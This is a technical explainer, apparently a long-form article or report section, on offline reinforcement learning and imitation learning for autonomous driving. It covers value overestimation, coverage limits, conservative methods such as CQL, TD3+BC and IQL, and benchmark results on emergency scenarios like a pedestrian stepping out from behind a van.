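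In one of their experiments, two copies of the same algorithm were trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both learned from the same million steps of data, but only one copy controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps recorded by a skilled controller. It soon preferred actions that the controller never took, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

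More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar trained a different algorithm on expert recordings of another simulated robot. None of the runs succeeded, and increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 steps did not solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data.

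Noguchi and Yamamoto found the same weakness in driving. Their method normally combines learning from rewards with direct copying of expert paths. When they removed the copying, the policy collided in 87.3 per cent of runs in safety-critical scenes, even though the reward was still higher for paths close to an expert's. With a small weight on copying, it collided in 29.9 per cent. Five policies trained by imitation had collision rates from 38.2 to 90.6 per cent. Small differences mean little with only 20 safety-critical scenes, but the drop from 87.3 to 29.9 per cent is large.

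### Overestimation from noise alone

Value estimates can also be too high for actions that are in the recordings, because choosing the largest of several unbiased estimates introduces a bias. Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the network's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The largest of the ten estimates will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or about 31.

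The upward bias from picking the action with the highest estimated value grows with the number of actions. Noguchi and Yamamoto's policy chooses among 4,096 paths. If the errors in the paths' estimated values were independent, with a standard deviation of 20, the largest would average about 3.6 standard deviations, or 72. Similar paths probably have similar errors, so the real bias should be smaller.

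*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always earns a reward of 0.5. Every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose the data contain the best action hundreds of times and ten of the others once each. The chance that at least one of those ten happened to earn 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent, and a learner that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward will then choose such an action over the best one. In driving, the lucky action could be a swerve into the oncoming lane, recorded once when the lane happened to be empty. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of at least 500 examples there are problems on which picking the highest average does badly, even if the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the data.

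### The coverage that guarantees need

Researchers have tried to establish when an offline learner is certain to find a good policy if it has enough data. Most of their guarantees require *coverage*, which compares how often a good policy would take an action in a situation with how often the recordings contain it:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of the good policy $\pi$'s steps in which it is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such steps in the recordings. If $\pi$ itself made the recordings, $C$ is 1. If $\pi$ brakes early for a pedestrian in one step per million, and the recordings contain this in one step per 20 million, $C$ is at least 20. If the recordings never contain it, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

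For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a suitably cautious learner loses at most about $\sqrt{C/N}$ compared with the best action, where $N$ is the number of examples. If $C$ is 20 times larger, the learner needs 20 times as much data. For a sequence of decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs

$$N\approx\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of different situations and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss in value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ is ten billion. They also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million. For camera images, $S$ is practically unlimited. The formula is therefore no use for deciding how many miles to record, but it does identify the most damaging gaps, which are the actions a good policy needs and the recorded drivers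 hardly ever took.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives human driving as an example of data that cover only what people do. With such data, the realistic goal is a policy about as good as the recorded drivers.

Even that guarantee applies only to the average drive. Suppose an emergency occurs in one drive in 100,000, and failing to handle it lowers the score by 95 points (from −5 to −100). A policy that fails every time loses less than 0.001 points per drive on average, so it could satisfy a strict guarantee and still be useless in emergencies.

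### Limits that more data may not remove

Without coverage, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that with $A$ actions and $H$ decisions, a learner may need on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ recorded attempts, provided there are more than $H$ different situations. This holds even if the people collecting the data follow the best plan they could have made in advance. With two actions and two seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, $A^H$ is about a million. The hardest such problems resemble a combination lock that opens only for one exact sequence. Braking is easier, because many slightly different ways of braking will stop the car.

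Being able to generalise from recorded actions to similar ones does not guarantee that a network will need less data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*. They assume that the value of any policy is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the recordings cover all the features evenly. With only one decision, a modest amount of data is enough. With $H$ decisions, the worst case needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ examples, or about ten million for ten features and ten decisions. The number is so large because each target includes the errors of later estimates, and each step can multiply those errors. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar result and shows that learning by trial and error can need exponentially less data.

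Some problems remain hard even with full coverage. In *Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which $C$ is at most 16 for every possible policy and the learner can represent every policy's values exactly. Any method still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ examples, a number that grows without limit as the number of situations increases. The difficulty comes from data about situations that no policy can reach, such as a cleaning robot being on a shelf because somebody placed it there.

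Recordings of real drives contain only reachable situations, but Foster and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker limit for such data too. Che describes a more encouraging result for datasets that keep each attempt whole instead of splitting it into separate steps. It holds only if the data cover everything any policy might do, which in traffic would include swerving into oncoming cars.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that covering the best policy is not enough, even if the learner can represent every training target exactly. In the paper's example, two opening moves lead to places where the best possible outcome is almost the same, but the recordings contain the action that achieves it in only one of those places. The learner should go there, but it can't easily tell which move leads there,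 because it would have to detect a small difference in the first reward or see the same intermediate situation more than once. A learner can therefore know the values almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe.

These examples are deliberately constructed worst cases. They rule out a general guarantee for offline learning under the stated conditions, but they don't prove that driving is as difficult.

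### Why emergencies are worse than the average case

Few recordings contain a serious collision, and in most recorded emergencies the driver avoids one. The −100 penalty that should keep the policy away from a dangerous action is therefore almost absent from the data.

Road recordings also contain no rewards, so somebody has to identify each collision and decide how large its penalty should be. This choice has a large effect. In Noguchi and Yamamoto's tests, the policy trained with a penalty of −10 collided in 28.1 per cent of safety-critical runs, compared with 46.2 per cent at −5 and 37.2 per cent at −20. The policy trained with −20 also completed less of its route in ordinary driving.

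The reward function also needs to penalise near-crashes. If it penalises only contact, stopping one metre short of a pedestrian scores the same as stopping five metres short. The policy then learns little about safety margins from near-crashes, even though they are more common than crashes.

The drivers may also have reacted badly. If all of them took a second to brake, the value of braking after half a second is a guess, like the value of swerving. This guess might be good, because braking a little earlier is similar to what the drivers did, but the learner cannot distinguish it from a bad guess.

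Bad driving in the data can also distort the values of normal actions. Noguchi and Yamamoto's best dataset came from one imitation-trained policy with two levels of random noise. When they replaced the noisier half with completely random driving, the collision rate in safety-critical runs rose from 28.1 to 74.7 per cent. They suggest that driving straight on looked good compared with so many senseless actions, so the policy kept going when it should have stopped.

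Value estimates can also go wrong when drivers in the recordings respond differently to the same situation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* that keeping a policy close to conflicting actions can push it towards an ineffective average. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average path leads into the obstacle.

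Finally, the other people in a recording reacted to what the recorded driver did, and they can't react to anything else. Suppose a driver brakes and another car merges into the gap. The policy then evaluates keeping its speed instead, a very common action in the recordings as a whole. The other driver would probably have waited, but the recording still shows the car merging.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, call this *interaction distribution shift*. They measure it by comparing how likely the others' recorded movements are after the recorded path and after the new one:

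$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(\text{others' movements}\mid\text{recorded path})}{p(\text{others' movements}\mid\text{new path})}$$

If the other car merges 80 per cent of the time when the recorded driver brakes, and 2 per cent of the time when the driver keeps going, the ratio is 40 and $\Delta_I$ is about 3.7. The problem is easy to miss because the recordings support the new action on its own, but not its combination with the other car's movements.

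Selim and colleagues tested policies on difficult nuPlan scenes. When the simulated cars reacted, imitation scored 68.2, offline reinforcement learning 70.1, and a version that also penalised $\Delta_I$ 72.9. When all other road users repeated their recorded movements, the three scores were within half a point of one another. The reactive scores varied by one to two points between checkpoints, so the gains are modest, but a test with replayed traffic would not have shown them. Because pedestrians in nuPlan always repeat their recorded movements, even the reactive test can't measure this problem for the pedestrian behind the van.

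### What imitation avoids, and how its errors compound

Imitation learning copies what drivers did instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value, so it is unlikely to produce a swerve that no driver made. In the emergency with the van, a good imitator brakes as late as the drivers did and hits the pedestrian at reduced speed. An offline policy that wrongly estimates the swerve's value at +5 swerves into oncoming traffic.

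Whether it is better to copy drivers or compare the values of actions depends partly on how many drivers did the right thing. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for a single decision, if the best action makes up more than half the data, the expected loss from copying the most common action falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. If the best action makes up less than half, copying the majority can fail however much data there is, but a cautious learner that compares values still improves with more data. For example, if only five of 20 drivers braked early enough, the majority is wrong and the policy needs to learn from outcomes.

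When there are many decisions in a row, imitation also suffers from drift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this makes the bound on its errors grow with the square of the number of decisions, and a simple case shows why. Suppose the policy makes its first mistake at any given step with probability $\varepsilon$, and gets every later step wrong because it is now in unfamiliar situations. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $H-t+1$ steps, and the expected total is roughly

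$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

The emergency with the van lasts about 1.5 seconds, or 15 decisions. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives only 0.12 wrong steps, so drift during the emergency is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that the error rate is averaged over all recorded driving, so a policy can get every emergency wrong without noticeably raising it. Drift before the emergency can also matter more than drift during it, since a car that has wandered towards the oncoming lane may create an emergency.

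*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that the policy itself gets into, and tests it on steering a car in a racing game. On a public road, the policy would have to get into dangerous situations before the expert could label them.

### How imitation picks up false cues

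Imitation training scores a policy only on how well it matches the driver's action, so the policy can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the action, even if the driver was responding to something else. In Noguchi and Yamamoto's example, a policy brakes when it detects the brake lights of the car in front. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 cases of braking, and in 990 of them the car in front was braking too. A policy that uses only the lights gets 99 per cent of the cases right. Learning to recognise pedestrians would improve its score by at most one percentage point, but the ten cases it gets wrong may be the ones in which somebody's life is at risk.

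The car's own motion can also be a false cue. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds, the recording contains 30 decisions to brake, and in 29 of them the car was already braking. A policy that continues whatever the car is doing gets those 29 right but never starts to brake. It would score very well in an open-loop test, where the recorded driver starts braking for it, but would hit the pedestrian in a closed-loop test, where the policy controls the car.

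Adding rewards helps only if the recordings include cases where the cue is wrong, such as a driver who doesn't brake because the car in front didn't, and then hits someone. Estimating values can also introduce new false cues. People brake hardest when the danger is greatest. If the car's sensors missed whatever alarmed the driver, the recordings show hard braking in apparently normal traffic, sometimes followed by a crash. The network may then learn that hard braking leads to crashes.

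## Keeping an offline policy close to the recordings, and what that costs

In 2020 and 2021 researchers published several ways to stop an offline policy from relying on inflated value estimates for unrecorded actions. Most offline driving methods from 2025 and 2026 combine or refine them. They all make it harder for the policy to choose an unrecorded action. This is useful when the action is dangerous, but it also happens when the action is the only one that would prevent a crash.

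### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced, changes how the value network trains. As well as matching its usual targets, the network has to lower its estimates for actions the policy favours and raise them for actions the drivers took. A simple version minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

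Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the recordings, $y$ is the training target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a table holds a separate value for every action, the minimum is at

$$\hat Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the policy takes the action in that situation and $\mu(a\mid s)$ is how often the drivers did. Suppose one driver in 1,000 swerved for the pedestrian and happened to find the oncoming lane empty, which gives swerving a target of −2, compared with −5 for braking. If the policy swerves half the time and $\alpha$ is 1, the penalty is 0.5/0.001 − 1 = 499 points. The estimate for swerving drops to −501, and the policy goes back to braking. If no driver swerved at all, nothing in the data stops training from pushing the estimate down further.

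The method guarantees only that the policy's average value is not overestimated, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. Levine and colleagues add that the estimates are often much too low. The penalty also depends on how the recorded drivers behaved. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on recordings of simulated walking robots and found that CQL performed worse as the share of random actions in the data grew.

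### Staying near the recorded action

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made one change to an existing algorithm, TD3, and matched the best offline methods of the time. The result, TD3+BC, adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded action (BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity that the policy minimises, averaged over the recordings:

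$$-\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))+\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action, $a$ is the driver's action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the value estimate counts. Suppose the driver braked, the squared distance between braking and swerving is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the network wrongly estimates +5 for swerving and −5 for braking, swerving gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 but incurs a distance penalty of 1, so the policy brakes. If the estimate for swerving were +20 instead, the gain would be 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and the policy would swerve. With this $\lambda$, the method blocks false advantages of up to 20 points, but the designer has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing how large the errors are.

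### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks the network for the value of an unrecorded action. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate how well the better recorded actions turn out in a situation, and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q(s,a)$. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the quantity that $V$ minimises:

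$$\lvert\tau-\mathbf{1}[x<0]\rvert\,x^2,\qquad x=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[x<0]$ is 1 if the recorded action was worse than $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$, good and bad actions count equally, so $V$ is their average value. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action.

Suppose five of 20 drivers braked early enough to stop, with a value of −5, and the other 15 braked late and hit the pedestrian at reduced speed, with a value of −60. Then $V$ is about −46 at $\tau=0.5$, −19 at 0.9 and −7 at 0.99. The policy then copies the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly it favours the better ones. With $\eta=0.1$, each example of early braking counts about 245 times as much as each example of late braking, so the policy brakes early about 99 per cent of the time. It does better than most of the drivers without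 relying on a guess about the value of swerving. But if no driver swerved, the policy can't learn to swerve by copying them, even if swerving would have been better.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Another approach trains several value networks, or *critics*, from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) called its version SAC-N. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) explains why it works: critics disagree more about unrecorded actions, so taking the minimum lowers the values of those actions more. If the critics' estimates have average $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and follow a normal distribution, then, as *UNIQ* (2026) describes, the lowest of $N$ estimates is on average

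$$m-c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. Suppose the critics' average is +5 for swerving with a standard deviation of 20, and −5 for braking with a standard deviation of 2. Two critics give −6.3 for swerving and −6.1 for braking, which is almost a tie. Ten critics give −26 and −8, so the policy clearly prefers braking.

Training many critics takes a lot of computing. SAC-N needed 200 to 500 of them to control Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. A variant called EDAC, which trains the critics to differ from one another, needed fewer than 50. Using many critics also helps only if their estimates differ where they are wrong. They all learn from the same recordings, so if those contain thousands of harmless lane changes, every critic may rate a swerve as harmless too.

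### When swerving is the right choice

Now suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead instead of 20 m, and the next lane is empty. At 50 km/h the car needs 16.3 m to stop, even with a delay of only 0.3 s, so braking alone can't prevent the collision. Swerving at 7 m/s² after the same delay would move the car about 2 m sideways by the time it reached the pedestrian, which could be enough to pass. Say braking is worth −60 and swerving −2.

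A policy trained with CQL will probably brake. If the policy always swerved here and $\alpha$ were 1, swerving would keep the higher estimated value only if more than about 1.7 per cent of the recorded drivers in that situation, or one in 58, had swerved. The recordings may not contain 58 such situations. A policy trained with IQL also brakes, because the recordings contain no swerve for it to imitate.

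With TD3+BC, the outcome depends on $\lambda$. At 0.05, the 58-point advantage counts for 2.9, more than the distance penalty of 1, so the policy swerves if its value estimates are correct. But a designer who wants to protect against false advantages of up to 100 points has to set $\lambda$ to 0.01. The real advantage then counts for only 0.58, and the policy brakes.

Ten critics could get this case right. If their estimates for swerving average −2 with a standard deviation of 20, and those for braking average −60 with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimates are about −33 for swerving and −63 for braking, so the policy swerves. If the standard deviation for swerving is 40, the two lowest estimates are nearly equal, but the policy brakes. This is consistent with the 2021 experiments, in which the ensemble methods chose a wider range of actions than CQL. Being able to choose more widely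 helps only if the critics' average is roughly right, and there is no recording of a swerve to check it against.

The good swerve and the bad one are equally rare in the recordings, so a restriction based only on how often drivers took an action treats them the same. The value estimate can distinguish them only if it has learned the difference between an empty lane and an occupied one from other driving or from practice in simulation.

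The restriction still improves the average score if it prevents more than about six bad swerves for every ten good ones it prevents. Preventing a swerve into oncoming traffic saves 95 points (−5 instead of −100), and preventing a good swerve loses 58. But the restricted policy hits the pedestrian whenever swerving is the only way to avoid them.

### Emergency braking at a hidden crossing

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) tested offline methods in an emergency much like the one with the van. In the CARLA driving simulator, a pedestrian steps onto a zebra crossing from behind a parked vehicle. The policy uses a forward camera and controls only the throttle and brakes, so it can't swerve. It learned from 22,101 steps recorded over 100 runs.

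The researchers wrote a program to add rewards to the recordings. It checks for a pedestrian on the road, a partly hidden crossing, or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. If the combined risk is high enough, the reward switches from encouraging speed to penalising speed near the pedestrian. The table gives results for 100 test runs per setting, with the crossing fully hidden. BPPO, the third method, starts from a copy of the recorded behaviour and improves it in small steps.

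| Method | Pedestrians in the scene | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 10 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| IQL | 50 | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| CQL | 10 | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| CQL | 50 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| BPPO | 10 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| BPPO | 50 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

CQL had no collisions in these two settings, but it often failed to reach the end of the road in time. If collisions were the only measure, it would look like the best method. Zero collisions in 100 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

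The reward labels mattered at least as much as the algorithm. When a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) supplied the rewards, BPPO's collision rate with 50 pedestrians present rose from 9 to 40 per cent. The researchers' own labels also differed considerably from human judgement. Of 1,315 real images, a human annotator marked 318 as unsafe, and their labelling program marked only 28.9 per cent of those 318 as unsafe. The program detected a largely hidden pedestrian whom the annotator had missed, but failed to detect one in plain view.

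The policies were trained and tested on the same crossing scenario. The tests varied the number of pedestrians, how many ran or crossed unexpectedly, and how much of the crossing was hidden, but they included no new kind of emergency.

### Copying an expert instead of the recorded action

Noguchi and Yamamoto use a variation on the idea behind TD3+BC. Copying their noisy training drives would mean copying mistakes, so their policy instead copies a path based on the nearest parts of an expert's drive. Without any copying, their camera-only policy collided in 87.3 per cent of safety-critical runs.

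Too much copying also raised the collision rate in safety-critical scenes. The rate was lowest, at 28.1 per cent, with a copying weight of 0.2, and rose to 35.9 per cent at 0.4 and 48.8 per cent at 1.0. When the policy copied the recorded actions instead of the expert's, it collided in only 17.9 per cent of safety-critical runs, but in ordinary driving it completed 16.0 per cent of its route.

The version that learned partly from random driving had the opposite problem. Its collision rate in safety-critical scenes was 74.7 per cent, but in ordinary driving it completed more of its route (72.0 per cent) and had a lower collision rate (35.8 per cent) than any other policy in the main comparison. In one safety-critical scene, it avoided a stationary vehicle by swerving sharply into the oncoming lane, while a more cautious policy slowed down and steered around it. In the paper's two illustrated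 head-on examples, all the policies crashed, though one stopped just before impact.

These tests come closer to new emergencies. The policy was trained on drives through ordinary scenes and tested on 20 separate safety-critical scenes, where vehicles were staged to approach from the side or front or to block the lane. However, Noguchi and Yamamoto don't list the kinds of collision in the training drives, so the policy may have already met the same kinds of emergency in other scenes.

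### Busier traffic and an unfamiliar town

*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It starts with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible action step by step. Such a model can learn that some drivers yield and others overtake, without averaging the two. Training then shifts the model towards recorded actions with better estimated outcomes, much as IQL does. When driving, DiDrive generates 32 candidate actions and chooses the one that a group of critics rates highest on average. The candidates should mostly resemble recorded actions, which limits the harm from a bad value estimate.

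The data consist of 1.1 million steps from one CARLA town, 80 per cent from expert policies and 20 per cent from random exploration. Guo and colleagues tested each method 100 times in that town and 100 times in a town that was not in the data. The table shows the results with 60 other vehicles on the map. Diffusion-QL is an earlier method that also uses a diffusion model.

| Method | Success, training town | Success, new town | Average distance, new town |
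|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 81% | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 66% | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 70% | 145 m |
| TD3+BC | 72% | 35% | 251 m |
| IQL | 33% | 58% | 264 m |

A run counted as a success if the car neither collided nor left the road within 1,000 steps, so a car that never moved could succeed. This helps explain how CQL had the second-highest success rate in the new town while covering about half of DiDrive's distance. DiDrive's eight-point lead over Diffusion-QL in the training town could be chance, since each figure comes from only 100 runs.

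IQL had the best overall results at the hidden crossing, but it had the lowest success rate of these five methods in DiDrive's training town. Lee and colleagues found similar reversals when they compared seven methods on 19 driving datasets. On a simulated highway, CQL scored 1,473 with data from a fully trained policy and −10 with data from an untrained one. EDAC scored 1,267 with the untrained policy's data, ahead of CQL and IQL. But in a scenario where the car had to overtake slower traffic, EDAC scored 946 on all six datasets, from random to expert driving, which suggests its policy hardly depended on the data. A developer therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking and needs to compare several on their own recordings.

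The new town tests whether DiDrive can cope with unfamiliar roads. Guo and colleagues vary the amount of traffic but describe no staged emergencies in either town, so the experiment doesn't show how DiDrive would handle a kind of emergency missing from its data. Even so, in the busiest traffic in the training town, DiDrive was within 2.5 seconds of a possible collision in 30 per cent of time steps.

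### When the other road users are part of the support

The methods so far consider only whether the recordings support the car's own action. Selim and colleagues, from the truck maker TRATON and KTH in Stockholm, developed a method, ICDP, that also penalises interaction distribution shift, the mismatch between a new path and the others' recorded movements. It compares how likely the recorded path and a new path are, each together with those movements. The loss of support splits exactly into two parts:

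$$\log\frac{p(\text{recorded path, others' movements})}{p(\text{new path, others' movements})}=\Delta_E+\Delta_I,\qquad \Delta_E=\log\frac{p(\text{recorded path})}{p(\text{new path})}$$

$\Delta_E$ measures how unusual the car's new path is in that situation, and $\Delta_I$ is the interaction distribution shift. In the earlier example, a driver braked and another car merged into the gap, and $\Delta_I$ for keeping speed instead was 3.7. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers brake in that situation and 60 per cent keep their speed. Then $\Delta_E$ is log(0.3/0.6), or −0.7. The total loss of support is 3.7 − 0.7 = 3.0, so the combination of keeping speed and the other car merging is 20 times less likely than the recorded one, even though keeping speed is better supported than braking when only the car's own path is counted.

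ICDP estimates $\Delta_I$ with two classifiers. The first learns to distinguish recorded combinations of the car's path and the others' movements from combinations in which the policy's path replaces the recorded one. The second does the same with the car's path alone. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves the part that concerns the interaction. Training rewards a high value estimate, which is the average of five critics minus their standard deviation, and penalises unusual paths and large values of $\Delta_I$. A copying term keeps the policy near the recorded driving.

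Selim and colleagues prove that perfectly trained classifiers would recover $\Delta_I$ exactly if the recorded and policy-generated examples have *common support*. Roughly, this means that every combination the policy proposes must have some probability of appearing in the recordings. A rare emergency may not meet that condition. If no driver ever swerved around a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the recordings can't show how the pedestrian would have moved during a swerve. $\Delta_I$ is then undefined, but the classifiers still produce a number, and nothing in their output shows that it is a guess.

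ICDP learned from about 740,000 stretches of nuPlan driving in 62 types of scenario, including some artificial examples of returning to the recorded path after a disturbance. On a random selection of nuPlan test scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 86.3, compared with 82.7 for imitation and 83.0 for offline reinforcement learning without the interaction penalty. On the harder scenes, it scored 72.9, compared with 70.4 for the best earlier planner in the comparison. Selim and colleagues chose the penalty strengths based on their average score across these two test sets, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new scenes.

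The results on InterPlan, the set of unusual scenes made by altering nuPlan, were mixed:

| Planner | Overall | Jaywalking pedestrian | Steering around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDP | 62.7 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| Flow Planner | 61.8 | 43.6 | 73.0 |
| PLUTO | 58.5 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 52.9 | 26.2 | 60.5 |

ICDP was the best of these planners with jaywalking pedestrians and the worst at steering around an obstacle. Its penalties may explain the obstacle result by discouraging unusual paths, but its reward for staying near the lane centre could have the same effect, and the experiments don't separate the two. Its score of 51.1 with jaywalking pedestrians is still below the 66 that a simple car-following formula achieved in the original InterPlan comparison, though the test set-ups may differ.

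ICDP's training data did not include InterPlan's altered scenes, though it may well have included similar situations. The jaywalking scenes, which leave time to react, are also easier than the emergency with the van. Selim and colleagues then ran the policy on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed another vehicle, handled being overtaken and drove around curves. They report no scores for the truck and no emergency trials.

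### Warning signs in a trained policy

Developers can learn the most by checking actions that have a high predicted value but little support in the recordings. For every hard test scene, a developer can log the policy's chosen action, its predicted value, how often drivers did something similar, and how much the critics disagree. Suppose the policy swerves, with a predicted value of −2, but no driver swerved in the few similar situations recorded. The developer should then run the scene many times in a closed-loop simulator. If the swerve averages −80, the value estimate is wrong, and the developer should look for the same error in related scenes. If the average is close to −2 and the simulator is realistic, the swerve may be better than what the drivers did. This check is needed even when the critics agree, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

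When a policy brakes and still hits someone, the developer should check which action had the highest estimated value before any penalty was applied. If swerving had a higher estimate than braking, the restriction caused the failure, and loosening it might help. If braking had the higher estimate, loosening the restriction won't help, and the developer needs to add examples of swerving, which will mostly have to come from simulation. With CQL, this check requires training a second value network without the penalty, because the penalty is already part of the first network's estimates.

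Good average scores can also hide failures in hard scenes. Of Noguchi and Yamamoto's policies, the one that drove best in ordinary scenes crashed in three-quarters of its safety-critical runs, and CQL avoided collisions at the hidden crossing partly by failing to make progress. The developer should therefore report collisions and progress separately for each kind of scene. The developer should also try several strengths of restriction and compare the results in the hard scenes, because the strength with the best average may be the wrong one for emergencies.

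None of the four driving studies deliberately left one type of emergency out of training and then tested the policy on it, so their results don't show how a restricted policy behaves when the recordings contain nothing similar to copy.

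## Finding hard cases in the recordings and giving them more weight

Restricting a policy's actions doesn't change its training data, which is still nearly all ordinary driving. Developers can change that mix without collecting new data. They score each recorded moment or clip by how *critical* it is (how much it matters for safety) and train more often on those with high scores. A policy can then learn more from the emergencies in the recordings, but it still can't learn what would have happened if a driver had swerved instead of braking.

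### How to score a recording

A common score is *time to collision*, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.9 m/s, it is 1.4 seconds. The score can't flag a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, even though a careful driver slows down at that point.

Another score measures how rare the driver's action is. Hard braking and sharp swerves score high, but a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian and carries straight on scores low until the crash. A third option is to train several simple models and measure how much their proposed actions differ. Disagreement can indicate danger, but it can also mean several actions are equally safe.

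People can also label the clips. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), researchers ran a planner on recorded scenes in simulation, and people marked 5,600 of 145,000 trajectories as realistic collisions or close calls. A network trained on those labels could then score new scenes. *nuReasoning* (2026) used a vision-language model to rate clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Human experts confirmed 81.72 per cent of the clips rated 5 or higher. They checked only those clips, so the figure doesn't show how many hard clips the model missed.

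### What weighted sampling changes

Suppose a share $p$ of the clips is critical, and training picks each of them $w$ times as often as an ordinary clip. Their share of training is then

$$\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)}$$

If one clip in 10,000 is critical and $w$ is 1,000, this is 1,000/10,999, or about 9 per cent. A batch of 512 clips contains about 47 critical ones on average. Without weighting, only about one batch in 20 contains any. Weighting should therefore make it harder for noise from ordinary driving to obscure the training signal from the rare cases.

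However, weighting adds no new variation. A dataset of a million clips would contain 100 critical ones. Over a million draws, weighted training would use each of them about 900 times instead of once, but they would still show the same 100 pedestrians, streets and reactions.

Weighting by rarity can also undo CQL's protection. In the earlier example, CQL lowered the estimate for a lucky swerve by 499 points because only one driver in 1,000 had swerved. If training uses that swerve 1,000 times as often, it makes up half of the examples, and the penalty for a policy that swerves half the time drops to zero. Swerving then keeps its lucky value of −2 and looks better than braking, which has a value of −5.

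### Six weightings for offline reinforcement learning

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained CQL policies on more than 100,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's fleet and tested them in closed-loop simulation on 1,000 others. The scores used to give hard cases more weight came from hand-written rules, disagreement among five small imitation models, or how rare the driver's acceleration and turning were. Guillen-Perez applied each kind of score to single moments and to whole scenes.

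| What training favoured | Collision | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CQL) | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| Nothing (CQL with some imitation) | 14.0% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Moments chosen by rules | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Scenes chosen by rules | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% |
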